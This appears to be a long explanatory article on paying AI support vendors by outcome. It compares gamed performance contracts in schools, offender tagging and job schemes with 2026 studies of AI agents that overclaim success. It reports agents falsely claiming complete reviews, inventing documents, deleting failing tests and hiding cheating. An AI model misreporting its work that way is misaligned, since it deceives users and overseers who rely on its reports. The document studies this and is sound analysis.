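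Clients take reputation into account when they negotiate. Banerjee and Duflo (2000), in *Reputation Effects and the Limits of Contracting*, collected data on 230 projects by 125 Indian software firms. Both the original contracts and the results of renegotiation varied with firm characteristics plausibly linked to reputation. Suppliers without a track record may have to accept worse terms to build one. Olken, in *Firms/Contracts Lecture 1*, notes that in theory sellers may need to take a loss at the start of a relationship, and that their contracts should change as it becomes established.

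This is good evidence that reputation is worth money, but it doesn't show that reputable firms report their work more honestly. A client that trusts a supplier may check less, as New York did.

Some evidence suggests that a close working relationship can protect the client when the contract doesn't. Gopal and Koka (2009), in *The Asymmetric Benefits of Relational Governance*, studied informal ties, such as trust, flexibility and the expectation of further business, in 105 projects by an Indian supplier. Stronger ties were associated with better quality only under time-and-materials contracts, where the client bore more of the risk. Under fixed-price contracts, they were associated with higher profits for the supplier but not with better software. If AI services work the same way, a close relationship with the vendor may improve quality for a buyer who pays by the token, but may not for one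 who pays by the outcome.

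## What happened when other services were paid by results?

A fixed-price software contract usually covers one large product, whereas a support agent handles thousands of small cases. Job training, offender monitoring, schools and call centres are more similar to the support agent's work. Koning and Heinrich (2013) report some evidence that performance-based contracts for public services raise measured performance, but often also cause distortions. Some governments have gone back to fixed payments or taken the work back in-house.

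Providers distort results in four main ways, any of which an AI vendor could use. They record results that didn't happen, choose when to report, favour easy cases, and neglect whatever the payment doesn't measure.

### Recording results that did not happen

Teachers in Chicago's public schools handled the answer sheets that the city used to judge them. After a standardised test, school staff erased stray marks and darkened faint ones before sending the sheets off for scoring. Nobody paid teachers per point scored, but the results mattered much more after a change of leadership in 1996, especially for low-achieving pupils.

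Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, searched the answers from 1993 to 2000 for two signs of cheating by staff. One was a suspicious pattern of answers, such as a block of identical correct answers to hard questions in a weak class. The other was a large gain in marks that disappeared the following year, which they measured as

score = (rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)²

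Ranks run from 0 for the smallest gain among comparable classes to 1 for the largest. A class ranked 0.95 one year and 0.10 the next scores 1.71, while a class in the middle both years scores 0.50. Honest classes seldom show both signs, so Jacob and Levitt used the surplus of classes that did to estimate that at least 4% to 5% of classrooms cheated each year.

In 2002, the school system let the researchers check their method by retesting more than 100 classrooms under controlled conditions. The classes they most suspected of cheating had gained 28.8 points in reading on the original test, about twice the city average, but only 12.6 on the retest. Classes with large gains but ordinary answer patterns had gained 20.6 points on the original test and 21.1 on the retest. But the method misses a lot of cheating. When the researchers simulated cheating by changing three answers for a quarter of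 the students in a class, the method detected it 4% of the time.

Cheating by teachers rose sharply in low-achieving classes after 1996 but did not rise in the others. This is good evidence that higher stakes can lead people to falsify records. The equivalent for an AI agent is overstating its success. A coding agent that altered the tests it had to pass would be doing much the same as the teachers.

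A supplier can also bill for work that isn't happening without forging anything. The security companies G4S and Serco monitored offenders and people on bail in England and Wales, using ankle tags and home units that detected whether the wearer was in during curfew. The justice ministry paid for the monitoring rather than for an outcome, but it relied on the companies to report how much they had done. According to *The Ministry of Justice’s electronic monitoring contracts* (2013), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending auditor, officials had planned to check the companies' databases remotely but gave up in 2006 because of technical difficulties.

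In July 2008, Serco failed to fit monitoring equipment at one address because the owner refused to have the person there. Serco asked about the case several times but never got the paperwork to close it, and billed about £15,500 over almost five years. In another case, G4S charged for 935 days when no equipment was in place, although a court had confirmed early on that monitoring was no longer needed. Bail orders typically had no end date, but the companies' software required one, so G4S entered the year 2020 and Serco the year 3000.

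Both companies argued that they could not close an order until a court or other authority formally told them to. Serco said it had billed openly and in line with its genuine reading of the contract. G4S said it had explained its billing to the ministry in 2009, though its new management accepted that charging for periods without monitoring was not appropriate. The National Audit Office took no view on which reading of the contract was correct. Under the companies' reading, they could keep charging until they were told to close the order, much as some AI vendors earn a fee when a customer doesn't respond.

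The ministry became suspicious only in 2013, when G4S supplied data for a new tender and the average length of its orders looked odd. In *Thursday 19th December 2013*, a statement to Parliament, Justice Secretary Grayling (2013) said an audit had found charges for people "not in fact being monitored". Serco agreed to pay £68.5 million, including the cost of the investigation, according to the government's *Taxpayer compensated for overcharging as cross government contracts review concludes*. Russell (2013) reported in *Electronic monitoring overcharging was ‘unacceptable’, G4S admits* that G4S first offered £23.3 million in credit notes. The company settled the following year for £121.3 million.

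Both groups later agreed to pay penalties after criminal investigations, but for a different deception. The Serious Fraud Office's *Serco* describes a £19.2 million penalty for a subsidiary that had helped hide how much profit the group made from tagging, and its *G4S* describes a £38.5 million penalty for the same kind of offence. All five executives charged in the two cases were acquitted. The agreements therefore don't establish that anyone billed dishonestly for absent tags.

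Checks against outside records made false claims less profitable in the Work Programme, a UK scheme that began in 2011. The government paid contractors largely for getting long-term unemployed people into lasting jobs. A contractor earned a first payment after a person had worked for 13 or 26 weeks, and another after each further four weeks. The National Audit Office's *The Work Programme* (2014) reports that officials compared claims for the first payment with benefit and tax records and investigated a sample. They then applied the failure rate in each contractor's sample to all its claims.

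Suppose a contractor submits 1,000 claims worth £1,000 each, and 70 are false. A sample of 100 would contain about seven false claims. Reclaiming only those seven payments would recover £7,000, but reclaiming 7% of the whole bill would recover the full £70,000 the contractor gained from false claims. Applying the sample's error rate to the whole bill in this way saved the government £21 million up to March 2014.

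The contracts did not allow this for the later payments, and the government estimated that it lost £11 million on them. Most of the doubtful claims may have been honest, because more than three-quarters of the later claims that failed the checks seem to have been for people who were in work. Officials also estimated that contractors had not claimed for about 26,000 people who got lasting jobs. The checks may have discouraged contractors from claiming some real successes.

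### Choosing when to report

The US Job Training Partnership Act of 1982 rewarded local training centres for how many of their trainees had jobs, and at what wages, when they left the programme or 13 weeks later. The centres tracked these results themselves. *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2002) reports that rewards could add as much as 20% to 30% to a centre's regular budget, while a centre that missed its targets could get none.

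Centres also had some choice over when a trainee officially left. Suppose a centre needs 60% of its leavers to have jobs, and 55 of the 100 people who have finished training are employed. If it records all 100 as leavers, it misses the target. If it waits until the next year to record ten of the unemployed trainees, its rate becomes 55 out of 90, or 61%, and it gets the reward. A centre with no hope of reaching the target would do better to record every unemployed trainee immediately, so that they don't lower the next year's rate.

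In *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, Courty and Marschke (2004) asked whether such reporting was just an accounting trick or diverted time and other resources from useful work. They found that it harmed the programme's true goal.

An AI vendor could likewise leave failed conversations open until after a renewal meeting, so that they don't yet count against its success rate. It could also report a job as finished before any faults have had time to appear. A short deadline for complaints, such as HubSpot's 72 hours, has a similar effect.

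Timing can distort a performance measure even if nobody is gaming it. The Work Programme promised bonuses to contractors with a high ratio of current job outcomes to current referrals, but many of those outcomes came from people referred much earlier. If a contractor gets 300 people into jobs each month while its referrals fall from 1,000 to 600, its ratio rises from 30% to 50% without any improvement in its work. Referrals to the programme fell, and all 40 contracts were likely to qualify for bonuses totalling £31 million in 2014–15. With an accurate measure, the total would have been £6 million. A support vendor that divides the problems closed this week by the conversations opened this week could see its resolution rate jump in the same way after a busy season.

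### Picking easy cases and neglecting hard ones

Providers can raise their success rate by choosing people who were likely to succeed anyway, a practice known as creaming or cream skimming. Leaving the hardest cases with little help is called parking.

The evidence of creaming in the US training programme is mixed. One study that Heckman and colleagues review estimated that 61.6% of trainees would have found jobs if eligible people had joined at random, whereas 70.7% actually did. But centres didn't fully control who joined, since many people never applied, including some who had never heard of the programme. At a centre in Corpus Christi, Texas, caseworkers even favoured applicants with poor earnings prospects, because they preferred to help those in greatest need. A software vendor is unlikely to favour the hardest cases unless it is paid to.

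Heckman and colleagues also found that creaming barely reduced the training's overall effectiveness, since training raised earnings by similar amounts for most groups. They objected to it as unfair. Buyers also have reason to object, because they pay for successes that would have happened anyway. If an AI agent answers a question that the customer was about to look up, the vendor collects the full fee for saving very little work.

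The Work Programme's designers tried to prevent creaming and parking. Officials assigned people at random to the contractors in each area, so contractors could not turn away difficult clients, and paid more for success with harder groups. Contractors could still decide how much to spend on each person. In their bids, a sample of contractors planned to spend an average of £1,360 on each new claimant of a benefit for people with health problems or disabilities, but they later cut this to £630. They expected to spend more, £870, on each person in the largest group of ordinary jobseekers. Of these benefit claimants who completed the programme, 11% got a lasting job, compared with a target of 22% and about 12% under earlier schemes.

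A higher fee does little good if extra help rarely changes the result. Suppose £600 of support raises a disabled client's chance of getting a job from 11% to 16%, and the contractor is paid £6,000 for success. The support brings in £300 on average, a loss of £300. If the same £600 raises an easier client's chance from 27% to 42%, a fee of £4,400 brings in £660 on average, a gain of £60. The contractor would help the easier client despite the lower fee.

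The Public Accounts Committee's *Work programme* (2014), a summary of a parliamentary inquiry, says that higher fees had not stopped contractors from "parking" difficult clients, or giving them little help. Contractors replied that lighter contact suited some people better and that low success rates left less money for these clients than planned. The government also disputed the auditors' account of the facts. The finding that 46% of participants had heard nothing from their contractor for two months is weak evidence because it included people who had already left the programme. The fall in planned spending is better evidence because it came from the contractors' own estimates.

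An AI vendor can do the same by spending less computing time on difficult requests or by handing them to an employee immediately. If the contract measures success only among the conversations the agent keeps, each quick handoff also raises the agent's success rate.

### What the payment leaves out

The gains from training may take years to appear, but rewards based on results depend on earlier measurements. Heckman and colleagues checked whether the US programme's short-term measures predicted its longer-term benefits. They used an experiment at 16 centres that had randomly assigned accepted applicants to groups with or without access to training. By comparing the two groups, they measured the programme's effect on earnings and employment over 18 and 30 months. They did this for 43 overlapping subgroups, defined by characteristics such as age and education, and checked whether those with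 the best short-term results had gained most.

Trainees' short-term job results were mostly poor guides to how much training raised their earnings. In one comparison, each extra dollar in a group's average hourly wage on leaving training was associated with an extra $465 in earnings gains over 18 months, but the standard error was $395 and the wage explained only about 3% of the variation in gains. Many of the other relationships between short-term results and earnings gains were negative. One possible reason is that successful training may encourage people to go back to school, which lowers their earnings for a while and raises them later. A centre rewarded for quick employment would have little reason to encourage that.

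A measure may also become less reliable once someone's pay depends on it, as multitask theory predicts. In *A General Test of Gaming*, Courty and Marschke propose comparing how closely a measure follows an organisation's true goal before and after the measure begins to affect rewards. Using data from a public-sector body, they found evidence that the link weakened. A shop may therefore find that its resolution rate stops being a good guide to customer satisfaction once it pays its vendor per resolution.

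### Call centres paid by the call

Call-centre outsourcing is the closest parallel to AI customer support, because clients have long paid outside firms either for each call or for each call resolved. The best-known studies of these contracts are mathematical models, which show what a profit-seeking vendor would do but don't measure how often real vendors do it.

*Call Center Outsourcing Contracts Under Information Asymmetry* (Hasija, Pinker and Shumsky, 2008) uses a model based on one large vendor's contracts. In the model, a per-call fee alone leads the vendor to hire the right number of staff only if the fee is set at one particular level. Suppose one more employee costs $30 an hour and would answer eight calls that customers would otherwise abandon. At $3 a call, the vendor would earn only $24 from those calls, so it doesn't hire. The vendor avoids a $6 loss, but if each answered call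 is worth $5 to the client, the client loses $40 of value. If the fee is too high, the vendor hires people to answer calls that aren't worth the cost.

A client that outsources its call center may not know how productive the vendor's staff are. Paying by the minute gives the vendor a reason to let calls drag on, while paying by the call gives it a reason to rush them. Hasija and colleagues found that clients could manage such vendors better by combining fees with terms such as service targets and limits on how fast staff work and how many callers give up.

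Ren and Zhou (2008), in *Call Center Outsourcing*, model a vendor that decides how many people to employ and how much effort to put into serving callers well. In their model, paying for each call, or for each call resolved, can produce the right staffing level, but service quality is still too low because the vendor bears the full cost of extra effort while the client gets some of the benefit. Some contracts can secure both the right staffing and the right effort, and which one works depends on whether the client can observe the vendor's effort and write it into the contract.

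An AI agent can handle many conversations at once, so staffing matters less than it does in a call centre, but the quality problem remains. That problem also arises in a model where the client pays for calls the vendor resolved, whereas an AI vendor may collect the fee when a customer merely stops writing.

### Where paying for results worked

In the mid-1990s, Safelite, an American company that replaces car windscreens, switched its installers from hourly wages to pay per windscreen, with a guaranteed minimum. Lazear (2000) found in *Performance Pay and Productivity* that output per worker rose by about 44%. Roughly half of the increase came from the same installers fitting more windscreens, and much of the rest came from the new pay attracting and keeping faster installers. Workers shared in the gain, with pay rising by about 10%.

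An installer paid per windscreen could have rushed the job. But a badly fitted windscreen tends to leak or break, and the customer brings the car back. Safelite could trace the work to the installer, who had to redo it without extra pay. If rushing saves 20 minutes but has a 30% chance of leading to a two-hour repair, it adds an average of 36 minutes of unpaid work, more than the time it saves.

Aircraft engine maintenance provides similar evidence. An airline can pay the manufacturer for each repair, under a time-and-materials contract, or for each hour the engine flies, under a performance-based contract. A breakdown brings the manufacturer revenue under the first but costs it money under the second. Guajardo, Cohen, Kim and Netessine (2012), in *Impact of Performance-Based Contracting on Product Reliability*, found that Rolls-Royce engines were 25% to 40% more reliable under performance-based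 contracts, after accounting for the fact that airlines had not chosen their contracts at random. They linked the improvement to more frequent planned maintenance and better care at each visit. The data come from a single manufacturer, but the result agrees with the study of Indian software suppliers, which did better work when they had to fix their mistakes at their own expense.

### What separates the successes from the failures

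The table compares the cases on three points that affect how easily a provider can profit from a false or empty success. The last row describes a typical AI support contract.

| Case | Who records the result? | Does a failure show up later? | Can the provider choose its cases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windscreens | The employer | Yes, the customer returns | Little reason to |
| Aircraft engines | The airline can count the hours flown | Yes, the engine needs repair | Not once the contract covers an engine |
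| Work Programme | The contractor, with checks against official records | A false job claim may, but neglect often doesn't | No, but it can choose whom to help |
| US job training | The training centre | Only in a long study | Partly |
| Electronic tagging | The contractor | Only if someone checks | No |
| Chicago tests | School staff handle the answer sheets | Yes, in the next year's marks | Mostly no |
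| AI customer support | Usually the vendor | Only if the customer returns or complains | Partly, by handing cases over |

Independent records seem necessary but not enough. G4S and Serco could not choose whom to monitor, yet their charges were wrong for years because the ministry did not keep its own count. The Work Programme had better records and assigned clients at random, which limited false claims and creaming but not neglect. If a contractor ignored someone who then stayed unemployed, its only direct loss was a fee it had not expected to earn.

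The prospect of a failure showing up later also discourages overstatement only if the person responsible bears the consequences. A Chicago class whose marks had been inflated did badly the next year, but by then the pupils usually had other teachers. In contrast, the Safelite installer had to repair the windscreen, and the engine maker had to pay for the breakdown. An AI vendor may instead earn a second fee when a customer returns with the same problem.

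These are only a few cases, and researchers tend to study scandals and striking successes. Windscreens and engines are also physical products that fail visibly, so these cases can't show how well the same terms would work for a support conversation or a market analysis. Riskified, which approves online orders and guarantees them against chargebacks, is one of the few AI vendors in a position close to the engine maker's, because a bank records the failure and Riskified pays for it. But Riskified can protect itself by rejecting good customers, and a shop that looked only at chargebacks would not notice the lost sales.

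## How often do agents claim success they did not achieve?

Payment by results worked best for windscreens and aircraft engines, where failures were discovered without the provider having to report them. Researchers who study AI agents look for a similar independent check by comparing an agent's final report with a record of what happened.

That record can be the log of the agent's tool calls, which are the commands it sends to other software and the replies it receives. It can also be the state of the environment after the agent finishes, such as the contents of a shop's payment database. The two don't always agree. Suppose the payment system confirms a refund but never sends the money, and the agent announces the refund. A researcher who checks the database would count a false success, but one who checks the log would not. The database can also be correct when the agent's account of its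 work is false. For example, an agent might check only half the orders for duplicate charges, happen to find the only duplicate, and say it checked them all.

### OverclaimBench

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) checked agents' reports against their logs. Their test, OverclaimBench, consists of five jobs that each require reading between 100 and 519 files. The agents had to audit a billing service's security, review a company's cloud infrastructure, decide whether a payments program was ready for release, check 240 mathematical proofs, and plan a software team's work from a backlog of 210 issues. The researchers didn't break any tools or hide any files, and each job fit in the context window (the text a model can handle at once) of all eight commercial models tested.

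Those eight models ran in their developers' own command-line tools. Four others, open-weight models that anyone can download, ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. Each model attempted each job 20 times, but Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three jobs involving code, leaving 1,140 attempts. The agents were asked to explain how much they had reviewed, and nothing in the instructions pressured them to exaggerate.

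The reading test was lenient. A file counted as covered if the agent's tools, including keyword search, returned even one line that appeared in no other file. Files that subagents opened also counted. Even so, the agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of attempts (774).

Smyth and colleagues used an LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.8, to classify the reports, because software can establish which files an agent opened but not what the agent claimed about them in its report. The judge received each report and a list of the files the agent had and hadn't covered. It classified 19.6% of the incomplete reviews as disclosing the gap, 27.5% as not mentioning it, and 52.8% as explicitly claiming a complete review. Smyth and colleagues count the last two groups as misleading, which gives the headline figure of 80.4%.

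| Model | Covered every file | Admitted a gap | Did not mention a gap | Claimed a full review | Misleading share of incomplete reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 13% | 14% | 48% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% | 75% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% | 76% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 3% | 31% | 44% | 96% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18% | 8% | 46% | 28% | 90% |
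| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 15% | 30% | 55% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 21% | 8% | 31% | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 20% | 5% | 35% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 10% | 15% | 42% | 85% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 10% | 5% | 42% | 82% |

Grok-4.6 made the fewest explicit false claims, but it usually didn't disclose the files it had skipped, so its result depends heavily on whether silence counts as overstating success. The more thorough models were not reliably better at disclosing gaps either. GPT-5.6-sol covered every file about as often as Claude Opus 5, but was far less likely to disclose when it had missed some.

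Some of the claims were plainly false. In one attempt at the proof review, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read all of them in full. Others were ambiguous. Gemini 3.1 Pro said it had "cross-checked the 240 lemma files" after opening 21. Some agents did well on this test without finishing the job. Claude Opus 5 once reported that it had read 74 of the proofs line by line, and named the largest group it had left out.

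When Smyth and colleagues had the judge assess each incomplete review eight times, it gave the same answer all eight times for 91.1% of them. Most of the disagreements were over whether a review had claimed full coverage or just hadn't mentioned the gap, which doesn't affect the 80.4% figure. A consistent judge can still be wrong, and this one's developer also made three of the models it assessed. But its task was easier than that of a judge that reads only a support conversation, because it had information about which files the agent had skipped.

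### What the false claims concealed

Each job contained one to four planted defects, such as a billing service that stored full card numbers. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects they should have found, about 1.8 times the 32.4% missed by agents that covered every file.

Agents that admitted a gap in their review missed the most defects, 76.8%, though many of those reviews came from the proof task, where defects were harder to spot. False claims therefore don't seem to make a review worse in themselves. The agents mostly missed defects because they hadn't read the relevant lines. They reported 83.2% of defects when they had seen all the evidence and 1.8% when they hadn't. A false claim does harm by removing the reader's reason to check. A manager who knows that an agent skipped 113 proofs can ask someone to read them.

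Smyth and colleagues ran 1,200 further reviews with six of the models, requiring them to use subagents in half and forbidding it in the rest. With subagents, incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600, and misleading reviews fell from 276 to 183, so a buyer would be better off with subagents. The misleading share of incomplete reviews rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, which on its own would look like a decline in honesty.

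The 80.4% figure can't be applied to agents' work in general. Smyth and colleagues chose large collections of files with scattered evidence, partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce overclaiming. They also refined the jobs mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have made Anthropic's results look worse. They keep the files private so that future models can't train on them, which makes the results harder for outsiders to reproduce. The reading test is lenient towards the agents. In 17.8% of the attempts that covered every file, the agent saw less than half of the lines, yet claiming a full review did not count as overclaiming.

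### Reports from real coding work

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied how often agents mislead people in everyday use, which a test built from demanding jobs can't show. They used real conversations that software developers had agreed to make public. They compared 435 agent reports with the logs of the preceding work and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of the reports (37.24%).

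A claim is unfaithful if the records contradict it or if it goes further than they support. This standard is stricter than OverclaimBench's. In one case, an agent ran a code checker, kept only the line showing that the check had run, and reported "All clean," although that line didn't establish that the code was free of errors.

The 37% figure is the share of reports with at least one wrong claim, not the share of all claims that were wrong. In a later part of the study, Yang and colleagues assessed 2,356 claims from 409 of the reports, or nearly six per report. If each of six claims had an independent 7.5% chance of being wrong, about 37% of reports would contain at least one wrong claim. The actual errors were clustered, with 57 reports containing three or more.

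To find out what agents get wrong, Yang and colleagues separately collected 339 claims that agents withdrew or corrected after a user challenged them. Of these, 69.3% overstated success. The rest misdescribed a result, credited work to the wrong file or version, or gave a faulty technical explanation.

Many of the overstatements followed substantial work. One agent merged the requested changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result to the wrong repository and reported "Done". Another reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" when the successful health check was for the previous version. A buyer who looked for signs of activity, or even for passed tests, would have found them in both cases.

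Correcting such a claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.71 minutes. A few long cases raise these averages, and the medians are three messages and 5.57 minutes. The time covers only the agent's responses and tool use, not the time the user spent reading, testing and deciding what to write next, so it can't be used to estimate the cost in wages. Where token records were available, a correction used an average of 12,135 output tokens. At Claude Fable 5.2's price, those would cost a buyer who pays by the token about 49 cents, excluding input tokens.

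Yang and colleagues don't present the 37.24% as an estimate for all coding agents. Their sample comes from public projects whose developers chose to share their logs. Company projects may differ, and developers may not have uploaded sessions they abandoned. Random sampling error alone would be about 4.5 percentage points either way.

### What users notice

The disputed claims came from a larger collection assembled by Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*. In 20,574 coding sessions, they found 16,118 moments when a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 22.58% of these, the agent had described its own work inaccurately. That is about 18 cases per 100 sessions, though a single session could contain several. The count leaves out any problems that developers did not notice or fixed without telling the agent.

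Between February 2025 and April 2026, objections became less frequent overall, but a growing share of them concerned inaccurate reports. This doesn't establish that agents became less honest, because the share of false reports can rise even while their number falls, if other mistakes decline faster. The later months of Tang and colleagues' data also included more command-line sessions, where false reports made up 26.66% of objections, compared with 20.36% in code editors. Within each group, the rise was not statistically significant.

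In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) looked at complaints made to other users instead of to the agent. They searched 163,487 Reddit posts and extracted 6,623 accounts of an agent mishandling delegated work. Misrepresentation made up 17.3% of these accounts, including 10.3% in which the agent misreported its own actions. One user reported that an agent measured on how quickly it resolved support tickets began marking them as resolved before customers had confirmed that their problems were fixed. This is a single unverified anecdote, but a fee per resolution would reward the same kind of metric gaming.

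Complaints are a poor guide to how common a failure is. Mittal and colleagues described the failures to 73 experienced users and asked which ones they had encountered. The failures they had encountered most often were not the ones mentioned most on Reddit. Participants also expected the most serious failures to be the hardest to notice, and they rated misreported actions as both serious and hard to notice.

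### When the agent fails or the task is impossible

Some studies look only at tasks that the agent didn't complete. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) analysed 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations in which a language model played the customer. Software checked whether the agent had left the environment in the right state. The agents failed in 1,730 conversations and claimed success in 616 of those, or 36%.

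The same 616 false claims amount to only 6.2% of all the conversations, because the agents usually succeeded. For a buyer who pays by the outcome, the more useful figure is the share of claimed successes that are false. If the agents also claimed success every time they succeeded, that share was about 7% overall and about 12% for the airline and retail tasks alone.

The telecom tasks lowered the average, because agents claimed success in only 3% of their telecom failures, compared with almost half of their airline and retail failures. The simulated customer in the telecom tasks could check the result independently, which Advani suggests may have discouraged false claims. But only the telecom tasks had this feature, and they may have differed from the others in other ways. The rate of false claims also varied widely by model, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

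Advani classified closing messages by searching for phrases such as "successfully". A manual check of 200 cases agreed with the labels 91.5% of the time. The method may still count some agents as falsely claiming success when they accurately described what they did but did the wrong thing, such as refunding the wrong order.

In a second test, Advani used tasks in shopping, payment and other personal apps, where some agents finished by recording either "success" or "fail" in a database. Agents had recorded "success" in 75.8% of the 1,879 failures with such an entry. That figure excludes 3,120 attempts in which the agent stopped without recording anything, so false claims made up a smaller share of all failures. The models included GPT-4o and Llama 3, which are now old.

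Language models were bad at spotting the false successes in the customer-service conversations. Advani scored five LLM judges on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, and none scored above 0.65, even when given the full task description. Confident closing messages misled them. This is a concern for any buyer whose bill depends on a judge that reads only the conversation. But those judges were older models, and Yang and colleagues got much better results from a newer one that could search the agent's records.

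Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, made success impossible. They gave 11 models 200 tasks with obstacles such as a broken file reader or a document that didn't exist. They counted a report as deceptive when

Φ(report, goal) > Φ(record, goal)

where Φ is 1 if the report or record indicates that the agent achieved the goal, and 0 if not. The condition holds only when the report indicates success and the record indicates failure.

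When the file reader was broken, the models failed to report the problem in 62.5% of tasks on average, from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi K2. When the document didn't exist, they wrote one and passed it off as real in 45% of tasks. GPT-5 never did this. It often wrote a substitute, but said it was synthetic. However, when GPT-5 had no download tool, it didn't report the failed download in 72.5% of tasks.

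Many of the tasks required answers in a fixed format, such as a choice from a list. When Guo and colleagues dropped this requirement, the share of tasks in which GLM-4.5 hid the problem fell from 87.5% to 52.5%. A buyer whose software accepts only a number or a menu option may be giving the agent no way to report that it failed.

### Vendors' own tests, and cheating

AI developers now test for false reports themselves and publish some of the results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores its Claude 5 models on "false completion claims" in their system cards. In the card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic warns that the model may pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in its coding traffic.

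After its o3 model made false claims about its own actions, OpenAI rewarded models in training for admitting that a task was impossible, Smyth and colleagues report. When the later GPT-5.6 models left a review incomplete on OverclaimBench, they still hid this 93.6% of the time. Such training may help more when a task is impossible. GPT-5, whose system card describes measures against deception, was the only model that Guo and colleagues never caught presenting an invented document as real when the real one didn't exist.

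Cheating at a task is different from misreporting the work. The UK's AI Security Institute says a model has cheated when it goes outside the scope of a task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. An agent that deletes a failing test has cheated even if it reports the deletion, and an agent that follows every rule can still claim to have read files it never opened. A low rate of cheating therefore doesn't show that a model's reports are honest.

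An agent that cheats can still report falsely as well, by leaving the cheating out of its account. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* covers the institute's cybersecurity tests of five models. When asked afterwards about what they had done, the models said it was wrong less than half the time.

### Why the rates can't be compared

The studies count different things and divide by different totals. The table includes two of them twice to show how much the total matters.

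| Study | What the researchers counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | Reviews that hid a gap | Incomplete reviews | 80.4% |
| Smyth and colleagues | Reviews that hid a gap | All reviews | 54.6% |
| Guo and colleagues | Reports that hid a broken file reader | Tasks with a broken file reader | 62.5% |
| Yang and colleagues | Reports with an unfaithful claim | Sampled reports | 37.2% |
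| Advani | False claims of success in customer service | Failed conversations | 35.6% |
| Advani | False claims of success in customer service | All conversations | 6.2% |
| Tang and colleagues | Objections to an inaccurate report | All objections by developers | 22.6% |
| Mittal and colleagues | Complaints of misrepresentation | Failures described on Reddit | 17.3% |

Comparing two agents' false-claim rates can mislead even when both rates use the same kind of denominator. An agent that attempts only easy jobs will rarely fail, so it will make few false claims overall even if it hides every failure. An agent that admits most of its failures could make more false claims if it attempts harder jobs. A buyer choosing between them would need to know how often each agent fails and what share of its failures it admits, both measured on the buyer's own kind of work.

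The two studies also tested different models. Guo and colleagues tested models from 2025 and earlier, while Smyth and colleagues tested some from 2026, so a higher rate in the later study isn't evidence that agents have become less honest. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test, so Smyth and colleagues avoided test-like wording. If some models recognised the test anyway and were more careful, the results understate how often they misreport their work in ordinary use.

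None of these rates measures false billing. Most come from coding tasks or simulations, and vendors that charge per resolution use their own rules or judges instead of relying only on the agent's claim of success.

### What the rates don't show about intent

Most of these researchers chose not to address intent. Smyth and colleagues check only whether a statement matches the log. Guo and colleagues use the word "deception", but their definition doesn't require a plan to deceive. By contrast, METR, a group that evaluates AI models, selects cases for its catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* in which it judges that an agent deliberately acted against its user's wishes. Of the 44 incidents listed, 25 involve both overstepping the task and some form of deception. Such a list can show that these incidents happen but not how often.

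Some logs suggest that the agent had the information it needed to be honest. In one task set by Guo and colleagues, an agent searched for the dose of a drug and logged "Dose found: None", then gave a specific dose with a plausible explanation. This is hard to explain as a misread error message.

Other results suggest that agents often fail to recognise that something went wrong. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for facts that it could get only from a tool, such as an account balance, and made sure the tool never supplied them. When the tool returned an explicit error, the model never gave a dishonest answer under the main set of instructions. When the tool reported success but blanked out the value, 45.3% of answers were dishonest. This broad category includes invented balances, made-up excuses and answers that repeated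 unusable text as if it were the balance.

The overall rate fell from 14.10% to 0.87% when the model had to state, before answering, whether the retrieval had worked. Deliberate deception would probably not have fallen so much in response to one sentence. In the tests by Guo and colleagues, instructions to report problems and not to guess helped less, cutting the rate from 77.5% to 30% for GLM-4.5 and from 83.3% to 50% for Kimi K2. Those agents had longer jobs and often had to produce an answer in a fixed format. Their tools did return error messages, so a clear error is evidently not always enough to produce an honest report.

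A false report may also come from habit. Smyth and colleagues asked a model to sign off on a single proof that contained a faulty step. In some of its reports, the model described the correct version of the step instead of the faulty one and claimed to have checked the argument line by line. It may have recognised a familiar proof and written what such a review normally contains. Training that rewards reports for looking complete could produce the same habit.

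The rate at which a model overstates its success is therefore weak evidence that its vendor meant to mislead anyone, but a vendor that has measured this rate can no longer treat each false report as an isolated mistake.

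## Do prices shape what models report?

A price can affect what a model reports only if revenue influences how the vendor builds its agent. For example, the vendor might train the model on conversations that earned a fee, or keep whichever version of the agent earns the most.

### Training on the event that triggers the fee

Many models go through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader can be a person, another model or a simple rule. If the vendor bills customers by the same rule, the model learns to produce whatever the vendor can bill for.

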